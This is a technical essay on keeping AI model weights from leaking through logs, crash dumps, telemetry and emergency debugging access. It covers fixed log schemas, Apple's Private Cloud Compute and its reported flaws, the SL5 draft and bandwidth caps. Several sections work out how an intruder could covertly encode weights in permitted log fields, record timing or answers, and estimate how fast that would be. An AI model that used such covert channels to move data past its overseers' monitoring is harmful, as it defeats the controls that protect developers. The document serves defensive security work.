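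Taint tracking follows data while the program runs. The tracker marks the weights and every value computed from them, directly or indirectly, and stops marked values from reaching a log. In a language model, the mark spreads to the activations, the logits, the chosen tokens and the length of the answer. Engineers therefore have to remove the mark at selected points, such as where the server picks a token. Removing it is called declassification.

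Simple trackers also miss leaks that involve a decision. Suppose a program logs "A" if a weight is positive and "B" otherwise. Neither letter comes from arithmetic on the weight, so the tracker marks neither, yet the log reveals the weight's sign. A stricter tracker can mark everything the program does after such a decision, but it would then mark nearly everything. It would also have to follow numbers through GPU code, which would slow the server down.

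Some operating systems put labels on whole processes and files instead. A process that reads a file labelled "weights" acquires the label, and the kernel blocks it from writing to the network or to an unlabelled file. This still works if an intruder controls the process, because the kernel enforces the rule. The serving program must still send out answers and metrics, so a small trusted program, the declassifier, has permission to remove the label. The security of the weights then depends mostly on what the declassifier lets through, and on whether the kernel also controls devices such as GPUs that access memory directly.

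The table compares how these methods and a fixed schema handle four leaks. A fixed schema lists the fields a record may contain and the values each field may take.

| Method | Print statement in the operator's code | Library that logs activations | Core dump | Intruder in the serving program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving functions out | Stops it if there is no general-purpose log | Same | Stops it if neither the kernel nor the GPU driver can write one | Slows the intruder down |
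| Types that refuse to be printed | Stops it | Misses it once the library has the raw numbers | Misses it | Misses it |
| Static checks | Usually catch it | Need the library's source code | Miss it | Miss it |
| Taint tracking | Stops it | Stops it if the tracker covers the library | Misses it | Misses it |
| Labels in the operating system | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it if the file inherits the label | Stop everything except what the declassifier passes |
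| Fixed schema, checked by a separate program | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if dumps have no other exit | Limits the intruder to the permitted fields |

A machine-checked proof can show that one of these barriers works for every possible input, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The declassifier and the schema checker are the best candidates for such a proof because they are small.

### One log record before and after

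Suppose a calculation in layer 41 of a model produces a number too large for its format. An engineer in a hurry might have written a log statement that records everything to hand:

```
14:03:22 ERROR overflow in layer 41
input=tensor([0.82, -1.37, 0.05, ...])
weight=tensor([0.0123, -0.0045, 0.0310, ...])
```

If somebody has turned on PyTorch's full print profile, thousands of numbers appear in place of the dots. The record contains a direct copy of some weights, and the input next to them is one half of an equation for finding others. Under a fixed schema, the same fault produces this:

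```
error_code=7 layer=41 count=3
```

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | 64 codes, where 7 stands for overflow | 6 bits |
| Layer | 0 to 127 | 7 bits |
| Count in the past minute | 0 to 15, where 15 means 15 or more | 4 bits |

A separate program rejects any record with an extra field, an unknown code or a number out of range. No field accepts text, so none can hold a tensor. The program also adds the time and the server's name, so the server can't set them.

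With the first record, the engineer might have seen at a glance whether the input or the weight was abnormal. The second shows only where the overflow happened and how often, which is enough to find a faulty GPU or decide which layer to test, but probably not to explain an unfamiliar bug.

Many companies already use agreed field names for telemetry. The conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard, guide developers towards avoiding or redacting sensitive values, according to the monitoring company Splunk. But a convention only works if developers follow it, so a schema meant to protect weights needs a program that discards everything the schema doesn't allow.

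### Weight data in permitted fields

The schema checker can test whether a record has the right form, but not whether it is true. An intruder who controls the serving program can report three overflows in layer 41 when there were none, using those numbers to encode part of a tensor. The record above holds 17 bits, enough for one BF16 weight.

How fast an intruder can leak a model this way depends mainly on how often each server may send a record. If each of 1,000 servers sends one record a minute, the intruder gets about 3.1 MB a day and needs about 900 years to copy a 1 TB model. If each server may send 1,000 records a second, the same three fields carry 184 GB a day, and the intruder has the whole model in less than six days. The checker therefore has to limit the number of records as well as their contents. Servers should also report at fixed times, even when they have nothing to report,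 because an intruder could otherwise encode data in the timing of the records.

Using fewer fields and coarser values helps in proportion to the bits saved. Dropping the layer number and allowing only four levels for the count reduces a record to 8 bits, which raises the estimate from 900 years to about 1,900.

Aggregating counts across servers reduces the possible leak further. Suppose a collector adds up the counts from all 1,000 servers and passes on one total a minute for each of the 64 error codes. Each total is at most 15,000, which takes just under 14 bits, so the whole service releases at most about 900 bits a minute instead of 17,000. An intruder who controls only one server would also find it harder to send a message, because the counts from the other 999 add noise to the totals. But the operator can no longer see which server is failing. The collector could name a server once its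 count has stayed high for an hour, which releases a little more information. Since the collector reads the individual records, it has to be on the protected side of the boundary.

Better still, the operator can use other programs to collect any diagnostics that don't have to come from the serving program. The gateway that forwards answers to users can count tokens and time requests without the weights. This follows the rule that diagnostics should be reproducible without the weights. The serving program then reports only what other programs can't observe, such as overflows.

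Beyond a certain point, narrowing the diagnostics further helps little, because an intruder who controls the server can also hide weight data in answers to their own prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer can carry up to 16,600 bits, almost as much as a minute of records from all 1,000 servers. The limit on outgoing answers then matters more than whether the log has one more field.

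None of this protects the 32-byte key to the stored weights. A single server could leak the key in 16 minutes by sending 16 of the 17-bit records, so the key should never be in the memory of the program that writes those records.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented service that works this way is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple launched in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the service is designed to keep each user's data from everyone else, including Apple's staff during an outage.

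Apple's servers lack the remote shell and interactive debugger that administrators normally depend on, and nobody can switch on Developer Mode, which enables debugging functions on Apple devices. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they can't load or generate additional code while running. They have no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server, after several independent layers of review.

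Other parts of the design limit what a mistake can expose. Each server encrypts its data volume with random keys that it doesn't keep after a reboot, so a crash dump left there should become unreadable. The server also periodically recycles the memory areas used to handle requests, in case data remains in them.

Outsiders can check some of this. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of entering it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of source code for several components, including the program that filters outgoing logs. Researchers can also run the server software in a virtual research environment on a Mac, and modify and debug it there using demonstration models.

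PCC has some management functions. A contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas recorded while tracking changes to companies' documents, mentions "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities" and settings that operators can change while a server runs.

### What outsiders found in Apple's design

In *PCC*, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design in 2024 from Apple's announcement alone. It praised the design's security but noted that nobody can judge the restricted logs without knowing which fields they contain. It also warned that such logs may be too sparse to show when a model's performance is declining because users' requests now differ from its training data. A developer that protects its weights with a narrow schema would have the same problem, though it could test the model regularly with known questions.

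In 2026, a researcher found a way to send telemetry from an Apple Private Cloud Compute server to his own machine. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from a security firm that shares its name with the error tracker, traces this to a flaw in the program that sets up a server at startup. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the redirected data included token counts, response times and request identifiers. Apple's source code apparently marks some of this data as unsuitable for public logs. The article doesn't list prompts or weights among the data.

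The researcher worked only in Apple's research environment, and Apple paid him $150,000. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), says that an attacker needed a privileged network position and that Apple has fixed the flaw.

The attestation would not have revealed the change because it covered the approved software but not the writable files that influenced what that software did. Meta's AI service for WhatsApp had a similar weakness. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the service loaded some settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have added code that logged messages while the attestation stayed valid. A weight owner should therefore measure the log destination along with the other logging options.

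Publishing a server's source code doesn't prove that the server runs that code. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and compare the results. They also found that PCC servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published code, and accepted supposedly single-use tokens two to five times. Neither fault involves logging, but if the running servers differ from the published code in one place, the published log filter is weaker evidence of what the real one does.

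In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested a more basic weakness, which is that attestation doesn't show how an approved program behaves. They built a small imitation of PCC with two approved programs that processed photographs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical files for all 27 test pictures, but one secretly kept about 48 KB of data per picture, from which they reconstructed a 64 × 64-pixel version almost perfectly. The test shows that comparing outputs can't rule out a hidden copy, though it isn't evidence that Apple keeps anything. Comparing outputs would also miss a serving program that gave correct answers while encoding weights in its error counts. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting storage and outgoing connections and having independent reviewers check what a program is permitted to do.

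### The move to Google Cloud

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple needed the extra capacity for its most demanding models, which it had built with technology from Google's Gemini.

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the core requirements stay the same, including the ban on privileged access, and only Apple approves the software. Apple treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the system it has to trust, rather than relying on the trusted execution environment alone to keep the host out. Both therefore fall under the same rules on publication and access as Apple's own software. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two security chips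 or similar roots of trust from independent vendors.

Attested keys stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A weight owner could use the same arrangement to keep the weight key away from the program that writes logs.

Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes a four-level scale for cloud AI security that Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented at a conference that month. Audited, closed-off inference with tamper-resistant logs reaches only the second-lowest level. The top level adds defences against sophisticated side channels and against tampering with hardware before delivery.

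The extension matters for protecting weights because the company that owns the model no longer owns all the machines. It also shows that a design with almost no debugging access can work on the kind of hardware other AI companies use, although Apple has published little about how engineers run it.

### Google's and Meta's services

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, has an unusually clear rule for diagnostic output: nothing may leave unless a policy allows it. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes policies that apply to each piece of data and cover channels "such as monitoring, data logs, or core dumps". Naming core dumps is useful because a policy about logs alone could leave out the files most likely to contain weights. The servers also give nobody shell access.

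When a service needs usage statistics, Google sees only anonymous totals, for example with random noise added so that they reveal almost nothing about any one user. The noise wouldn't hide weights in the same way, because every request uses the same weights, and someone who collected enough noisy totals of the same quantity could average out the noise.

At launch, outsiders could verify less of Google's service than of Apple's. Google published hashes of the server programs and had an outside auditor review the design, but postponed public inspection of the attestation evidence to later releases.

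Meta acknowledged that confidentiality makes a service harder to observe and debug. sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) quotes Meta's warning that diagnostics could accidentally leak messages, and describes a filter that passes only permitted log lines, such as error logs. Permitting whole lines is less restrictive than permitting individual fields if part of the line is free text. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) lists structured logs, unstructured logs and remote diagnostics separately in its contents, so Meta evidently didn't replace everything with fixed fields.

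Meta also invited outsiders to check its logging. It promised to publish its virtual machine images so that researchers could report logs that might leak user data, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025). A review by the security company NCC Group (2025) included the logs and metrics inside the protected machines.

### What these services prove about weights

All three services were built to protect users' data. Their promises cover most activations and logits, since these depend on what a user typed, but not weights. If a server crashed while loading a model, before the first request arrived, a dump of its memory could contain the entire model and no user data, so releasing it would break none of the promises.

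These mechanisms can protect weights even though the promises to users cover only user data. A filter that admits only listed fields blocks a tensor whether it holds a prompt or a weight, and Google's default of letting nothing out would probably stop the dump in the example. However, Apple could add a field with statistics about its weights without breaking its promise to users. Outside researchers also have less reason to look for such a leak, because Apple's reward program for PCC flaws, which pays up to $1 million, lists categories that mention users' requests but not weights. Apple does say it will consider any serious security problem.

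These designs protect the integrity of model files. Apple guards them against alteration in the same way as its code, and Meta includes weights in its transparency log so that nobody can secretly substitute another model. Neither measure prevents people from reading the weights.

The operator can still read the weights. Apple and Google develop the models they serve, so they train and test them outside the protected servers and hold copies there. Even a perfect PCC server would not protect those copies. Research on private inference often assumes that the operator has this access. In *SpliTEE* (2026), for example, the service provider owns the weights, has to hide them from users, and can see everything the GPU does.

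Weights get more direct protection when one company's model runs on another's machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives two motives for confidential AI services, keeping weights from cloud operators and keeping prompts from model providers. Its example is Microsoft's Azure, which runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model and its software. PCC on Google Cloud probably gives Apple's weights some protection from Google's administrators too, but Apple promises this only for user data in its announcement.

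A developer could reuse most of PCC's design but have a different party check the server. In PCC, the user's device won't send a prompt to an unapproved server. For weights, the key service already does this check and withholds the key if the server fails. The developer wouldn't have to publish its software, because its own reviewers could inspect the source and rebuild the program, which Dittmar and colleagues couldn't do with Apple's.

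The developer would also need to cap the total volume of logs. Privacy services have little reason to do this, because a private message may be only a few words long.

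## Running and repairing a server nobody can look inside

When a server that emits only approved diagnostics breaks, engineers have to repair it without seeing what was in its memory. They can do most of this work on a copy of the server that holds random numbers instead of the real weights, but faults that don't appear on the copy are harder to fix.

### One fault from alarm to repair

Suppose a GPU tries to read an address outside the memory it may use, which engineers call an illegal memory access. The server sends one record in its fixed format, with an error code, a layer number and a count. Software outside the server takes the group of GPUs containing the faulty one out of service, moves the group's traffic to other groups and restarts the group. Users may notice a delay, and nobody yet knows what caused the error.

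The engineers first need to know which GPU function failed. A GPU dump without memory contents records this, but its registers may hold a few weights, so the dump stays on the protected side of the boundary. A small program there reads it and passes on three fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Function that failed | 4,096 names on a fixed list | 12 bits |
| Type of fault | 16 codes | 4 bits |
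| Number of thread blocks (batches of GPU threads) | 0 to about 4 billion | 32 bits |

The three fields total 6 bytes per crash. In one of Kaichao You's examples, the third field would have pointed to the bug, because a very small model had started 40,960 thread blocks. All three fields usually depend only on the software, the request and the tensor shapes, so a program could reproduce them without the weights. For crashes that do depend on the weights, the specification's exception has to allow these 6 bytes.

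Because GPU dumps slow the GPU down, Kaichao You recommends turning them on only once engineers can reproduce an error reliably. An operator who follows this advice gets only the error record from the first crash. As a compromise, the operator can turn on dumps that leave out memory contents on a few servers, since a recurring bug will eventually occur on one of them. The server should always stop after a fault. NVIDIA offers a setting that lets the program continue, but Kaichao You found that it can hide the fault while the program keeps running on corrupted data.

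Next, the engineers try to reproduce the crash on a machine that has never held the real weights. They install the same software and fill tensors of the same shapes with random numbers. A model with random weights writes random text, so the tokens it processes would soon differ from those on the server that crashed. The engineers can prevent this by feeding the model the original prompt and answer token by token. If privacy rules keep them from reading the user's prompt, a made-up one of the same length may be enough.

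On this machine, the engineers may use any tool they like. One CUDA setting freezes the GPU when a fault occurs, keeping all of its memory intact so that someone can attach a debugger. In production, whoever attached the debugger could read the model's weights, but here the weights are random numbers. The engineers may also need to recompile the serving software because, according to Kaichao You, vLLM's default build leaves out the information that links a fault to an exact line of code.

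The GLM-4.5V crash would probably have appeared on such a copy. A new function assumed that two of the model's dimensions were equal. In GLM-4.5V they weren't, so the function read past the end of its data regardless of the weights' values. Kaichao You chose this case to show how useful dumps are, so it is weak evidence of how common such bugs are. But programs calculate most memory addresses from tensor shapes, so this method is well suited to illegal memory accesses.

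If the copy doesn't crash, the analysis has to run inside the boundary. The engineers write a diagnostic program, test it on the copy and have colleagues review and sign it. The program then runs with the real weights and returns an answer in a fixed format. For example, it might report which of 128 layers first calculates an invalid address, an answer that fits in 7 bits. Seven yes-or-no questions could find the same layer, but each would need its own review, so it's better to program the whole search in advance.

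An AI agent could also read the full dump and return a short conclusion. The agent's model would have to run inside the boundary too, because its prompt would contain the dump. If only signed code may run there, the agent could choose among approved tools but not write new ones.

The engineers test the fix on the copy, sign the new version and start it on a few servers. Once the crashes stop, they remove the old version's hash from the key policy and delete the dump. If the server encrypts each dump with a separate key, deleting that key makes every copy of the dump unreadable, including backups. The engineers should delete the dump by a fixed deadline even if nobody has found the bug, because a bug that matters will cause another crash.

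### Faults that appear only with the real weights

Some faults make a model's answers worse without causing a crash. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that did this to some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic fixed it after 30 days. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers could in principle detect both from routing records and the answers, without access to the weights.

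The third bug was harder and involved two faults. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some of the operations to 32-bit arithmetic. Parts of the calculation then gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed the second fault. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

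The symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. A copy with random weights could easily fail to show such a bug, since its probabilities look nothing like a trained model's. But Anthropic eventually reduced the fault to a short piece of code and shared it with the compiler's engineers. It also published a picture of the code, so the code almost certainly contained no secret weights. Anthropic probably needed the real model to notice the bug and narrow it down, but not to demonstrate it to the compiler's engineers.

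Anthropic rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 even though it never reproduced the bug there. Rolling back is often the best repair for a server that nobody can inspect, because it requires only a record of what changed and when.

The postmortem is also the best available evidence on how access controls affect debugging. Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, and the company says this kept them from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. Anthropic also blamed unreliable evaluations and confusion caused by three overlapping bugs, and it didn't estimate how much each cause delayed the repair. The case shows that withholding conversations can slow a repair, but not how much slower repairs would be without access to weights.

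Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy, and continuous evaluations of its production systems. It did not announce any loosening of the controls. The evaluations can run through the inference API, so they suit a sealed server well.

Faulty chips cause another kind of hard-to-find error. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn of silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. A copy on another machine won't reproduce the error, because the fault is in one chip. Engineers can remove the weights from the suspect GPU and test it with random numbers, though a chip that fails only on certain values may pass. They can also run the same calculation on two GPUs inside the boundary and report only whether the results match, which takes one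 bit.

Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty because the weights decide which expert handles each token. If a crash happens only when one expert receives far too many tokens, a copy with random weights may never reproduce it, and engineers would have to force an uneven distribution on the copy. Other faults, such as running out of GPU memory, leave no GPU dump, so engineers have to diagnose them from the error record.

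### Rules for everyday operation

A repair procedure protects the weights only if people also follow it on ordinary days. Six rules cover most of what can go wrong:

| Rule | In practice | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| List every output | Each port, disk, console and management connection has a named owner and a maximum volume | A monitoring route that everyone has forgotten |
| Review new log fields | The author supplies a program that reproduces the field without the weights | A field that carries activations |
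| Limit retention | Dumps expire after a few days, while records of who opened them last for years | Partial dumps that add up to a model |
| Keep dumps off weaker networks | Engineers go to the data, using signed tools | The route that Microsoft once suspected in the Storm-0558 case |
| Require two people for emergency access | Access expires automatically | One stolen account |
| Plant marked tensors | Engineers search every downstream system for them | A default that changed in an update |

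A bandwidth limit forces the operator to compile the list of outputs, which is tedious. When Anthropic began restricting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, it had to work out how data was leaving them, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Retention limits matter most when another safeguard has failed. Suppose a driver ignores the setting that leaves memory out, and a large service produces one full dump a day, each from one of sixteen GPU positions at random. With a 14-day limit, the store would hold an average of

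16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁴) ≈ 9.5

different shares, or about 60% of the model. With a three-day limit, it would hold about 2.8 shares, or 18%.

### Planting marked tensors

Engineers can check whether these rules work by using a model whose weights aren't secret. They fill some of its tensors with a known pattern of numbers, run it with the production software and settings, and provoke every kind of diagnostic output they can, including crashes. They then search every log archive, crash store and monitoring system for the pattern. Any match reveals a path that real weights could take.

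The pattern has to remain detectable after software shortens or converts the data. PyTorch abbreviates large tensors when it prints them, so a pattern in the middle of one would never appear in an ordinary log. The search should unpack compressed files first, then look for the pattern as raw bytes, printed decimals and base64.

The test can cover activations too. Many layers add a fixed set of numbers, called a bias, to their output. If engineers set such a layer's weights to zero and its bias to the pattern, the layer outputs the pattern for every prompt.

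A search may find nothing because it is broken, so engineers should first write the pattern into a log by hand and confirm that the search finds it. They should repeat the whole test after each software update, because an update can make an output include more data even if the operator's own code hasn't changed. A Sentry update did this by removing the length limit on captured variables. The test covers only the failures that engineers provoke, and it can't detect an intruder who disguises the data.

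Marked tensors can also serve as bait. Anthropic lists honeypots, decoys that alert defenders when someone accesses them, among its protections for model weights. Defenders could plant a fake crash dump full of marked tensors to learn whether anyone opens dumps without permission and where the contents go.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026, as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Under the standard, all protected systems are on a network with no outside connections. Within that network are more tightly isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each inside a single facility. Only these enclaves have direct access to the weights.

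Only tested and signed software on an approved list may run in a Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments there, which rules out the notebooks that many AI researchers use every day. The accelerators must also reject unsigned code. Operators also have to prevent harmful combinations of approved programs. One signed program might copy a tensor to a buffer and another might send that buffer to a log, although neither leaks anything alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or merging operations into larger units that reviewers have checked as a whole.

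Code that hasn't passed full review may run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined machines that can't access the weights. A copy of the server with random weights could run there.

The draft requires two people to approve sensitive commands (dual authorisation). Each organisation chooses which commands count as sensitive, with emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Only people with that clearance may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. They must also accompany any technician who visits to make repairs.

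The last barrier is a hardware limit on outgoing traffic. Thiergart and colleagues rely on it to hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attack. They also require regular tests of whether data can get out, but they let each organisation decide how often to run them and don't describe a method. One method would be to plant tensors and check whether they get out.

A public inference service couldn't comply with this draft, which allows the protected network no external connections. The draft is meant for developers who use their models internally, above all for automated AI research. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the task force's co-lead, listed as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. A public service can still adopt the rules for Weight Enclaves, but it would have to add an outbound path for answers, which the draft doesn't provide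 for.

### What the drafts leave out

Thiergart and colleagues don't mention crash dumps, debug modes or hardware test ports, and they don't specify what logs may contain or how long to keep them. They require tamper-evident logs of attestation checks, which makes alterations detectable but doesn't restrict what the logs contain. Data transfers too large for the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media, and no rule bars crash dumps from that media, so an operator should add one.

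The omissions are understandable, because the first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and an operator can change a logging setting in an afternoon. SP 800-53 also has general controls for error messages, audit records and maintenance tools. But test ports are part of the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves warn that buyers must agree on security features with manufacturers before a chip's design is final. A requirement to lock test and debugging functions therefore belongs in an early version.

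NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until late September. Guo and Tomlinson mostly ask for more logging, including of users' requests, the model's responses, and access to data and models. They also warn about management controllers and about GPU memory that still holds one customer's data when the next customer starts using it, and they suggest limiting the rate of traffic at the gateways of some high-security data centres. They say nothing specific about crash dumps or debug ports, and they don't treat logs as a way weights could leak.

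Most of the logging they want is compatible with protecting weights, because a gateway can record requests and responses without access to the model. One of their suggestions for recovering from failures is to store activations and gradients so that the remaining machines can repeat only the lost part of a calculation. Those tensors can reveal weights, so they need the same protection as a dump.

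Older standards don't fill the gap either. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of widely used security standards, found that they weren't designed for AI training. They lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and FAI recommends written response plans for such events. One of these plans should cover weights found in a log and set out who may look at the file, how to find the other copies and which access records to save first.

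### How tight a bandwidth cap can be

A cap on outgoing data limits how much a thief can steal over the network by any method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB that way. But the cap also has to leave room for users' answers. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify an exact limit, and they say that operators need other controls if the model isn't much larger than the necessary output.

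A cap on outgoing data may not be enough to protect the weights of a large public service. At four bytes per token, a service that produces 100 billion tokens a day sends out about 400 GB of text. Brown and colleagues showed that weights compress well, so the operator has to compare the cap with the compressed size. At sixteenfold compression, a 2 TB model takes up 125 GB, less than a third of one day's output. An intruder who replaced every answer with weight data could send out the model in under eight hours, though users would notice at once. Hiding the data in 1% of the traffic would take about a month.

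Operators can reduce the amount of data that has to leave the server. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning inside the enclave and sending out summaries instead of raw results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers, because text usually compresses better than weights. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, to 40 GB a day, the 125 GB model would still fit into about three days of traffic. The paper also outlines a stricter arrangement in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, and the weaker model writes the full text.

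Diagnostics need far less capacity than answers, so they should have a separate channel with its own cap. If 1,000 servers each send a short record every minute, 100 MB a day is enough for all the records, including their addresses and times. Sending out the compressed model at that rate would take more than three years. A 62.5 GB dump from a single GPU would take 625 days, compared with less than four hours using the capacity reserved for answers.

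*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends the further rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. This would block crash dumps, which match no request. It would also block ordinary telemetry, unless the collector requested each server's record at fixed times. The rule doesn't limit message size, so it doesn't replace a cap.

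In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary bandwidth controls. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed, and said it might one day have to move its weights to networks with no outside connections.

### What it costs

No published study measures how much longer repairs take on a sealed server. The delay probably depends on whether engineers need to restore the service or understand the fault. They can restore the service by restarting, rolling back or moving traffic, all without seeing any weights. Understanding the fault takes longer because they have to write, review and sign each diagnostic program. If that takes four hours, five attempts take 20 hours of work, while an engineer with a live debugger might try five ideas in ten minutes.

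Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. This was an expert's judgement about separating information in general, not about debugging.

Incident response is also harder. Investigators who suspect an intruder usually copy a server's memory before switching it off. On an inference server that copy contains the weights, so they have to analyse it inside the boundary with tools signed in advance, and they can't simply give it to an outside firm or the police. The deadline for deleting dumps conflicts with the need to preserve evidence, so two authorised people should be able to suspend the deadline for a particular case, as long as the dump stays where it is.

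Restricted diagnostics hamper security monitoring less, because every request and answer is still visible at the gateway. Traffic among the accelerators is harder to monitor. According to FAI, there are often no points where defenders could inspect it, and its volume may make ordinary monitoring infeasible. Restricting diagnostics makes this problem somewhat worse.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may be hindered most. It relies on activations, which take up a great deal of space. For a model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, saving one set of activations per layer takes about 1.6 MB per token, or 1.6 TB for a million tokens. That is more than any useful cap on outgoing data would allow, and the activations could reveal the weights.

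Thiergart and colleagues therefore place this research inside the Weight Enclaves, but their ban on interactive coding means researchers can't explore the protected model freely. They would have to develop each experiment on another model and then submit it for signing. This also makes safety work harder, because interpretability is one way to check whether a model has dangerous goals. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether their checks on running code are practical for interpretability work.

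### Whether to keep emergency access

One argument for keeping emergency access is that a fixed set of diagnostic tools may be unable to explain faults that nobody foresaw. If hospitals or power companies depend on the model, a long outage can hurt people. In its note on dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety demands an immediate response. A developer may also need to examine a model that has begun to behave dangerously. If there is no official way in, engineers under pressure may create an unofficial one that has no expiry time and leaves no record.

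Anthropic's system for ordinary access to weights is one example of a controlled route. An employee needs a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

The case for removing emergency access is that an attacker can use it too, and can cause the emergency that justifies it by crashing the server repeatedly. Emergency access can also quickly become routine, because hardware in the densest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Exceptions accumulate as well. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do.

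Two-person approval helps less if many people can approve. Suppose each approver's account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and any two accounts can approve a request. The chance that at least two are compromised that year is about 12% with 30 approvers and about 0.4% with five. The real figures would probably be higher, because breaking into one account often makes it easier to break into another.

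Apple bans privileged access even during outages, which suggests that a large company considers it practical to run a server nobody can look inside. However, Apple can test the same models freely elsewhere. RAND's ban on outside devices at SL5 is just as strict.

Much of the disagreement disappears if engineers' emergency access to the server excludes the weights. An engineer could open a shell on a failed server only after the server had erased its memory, and the key service would not give it access to the weights again until it had restarted with an approved image. This is enough for repairing disks, networks and settings. Erasing the memory also destroys any evidence in it, so if someone may need to analyse that evidence, the server should first save a dump inside the boundary.

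In rare cases, such as a suspected intrusion or dangerous behaviour, a person has to examine a live model. For a developer aiming at SL5, the safest arrangement is for two custodians to do this inside the facility, with the outgoing connection unplugged. A developer at a lower security level will probably keep remote emergency access for some time. That access should have few approvers, a short time limit and an alert to the security team each time someone uses it.
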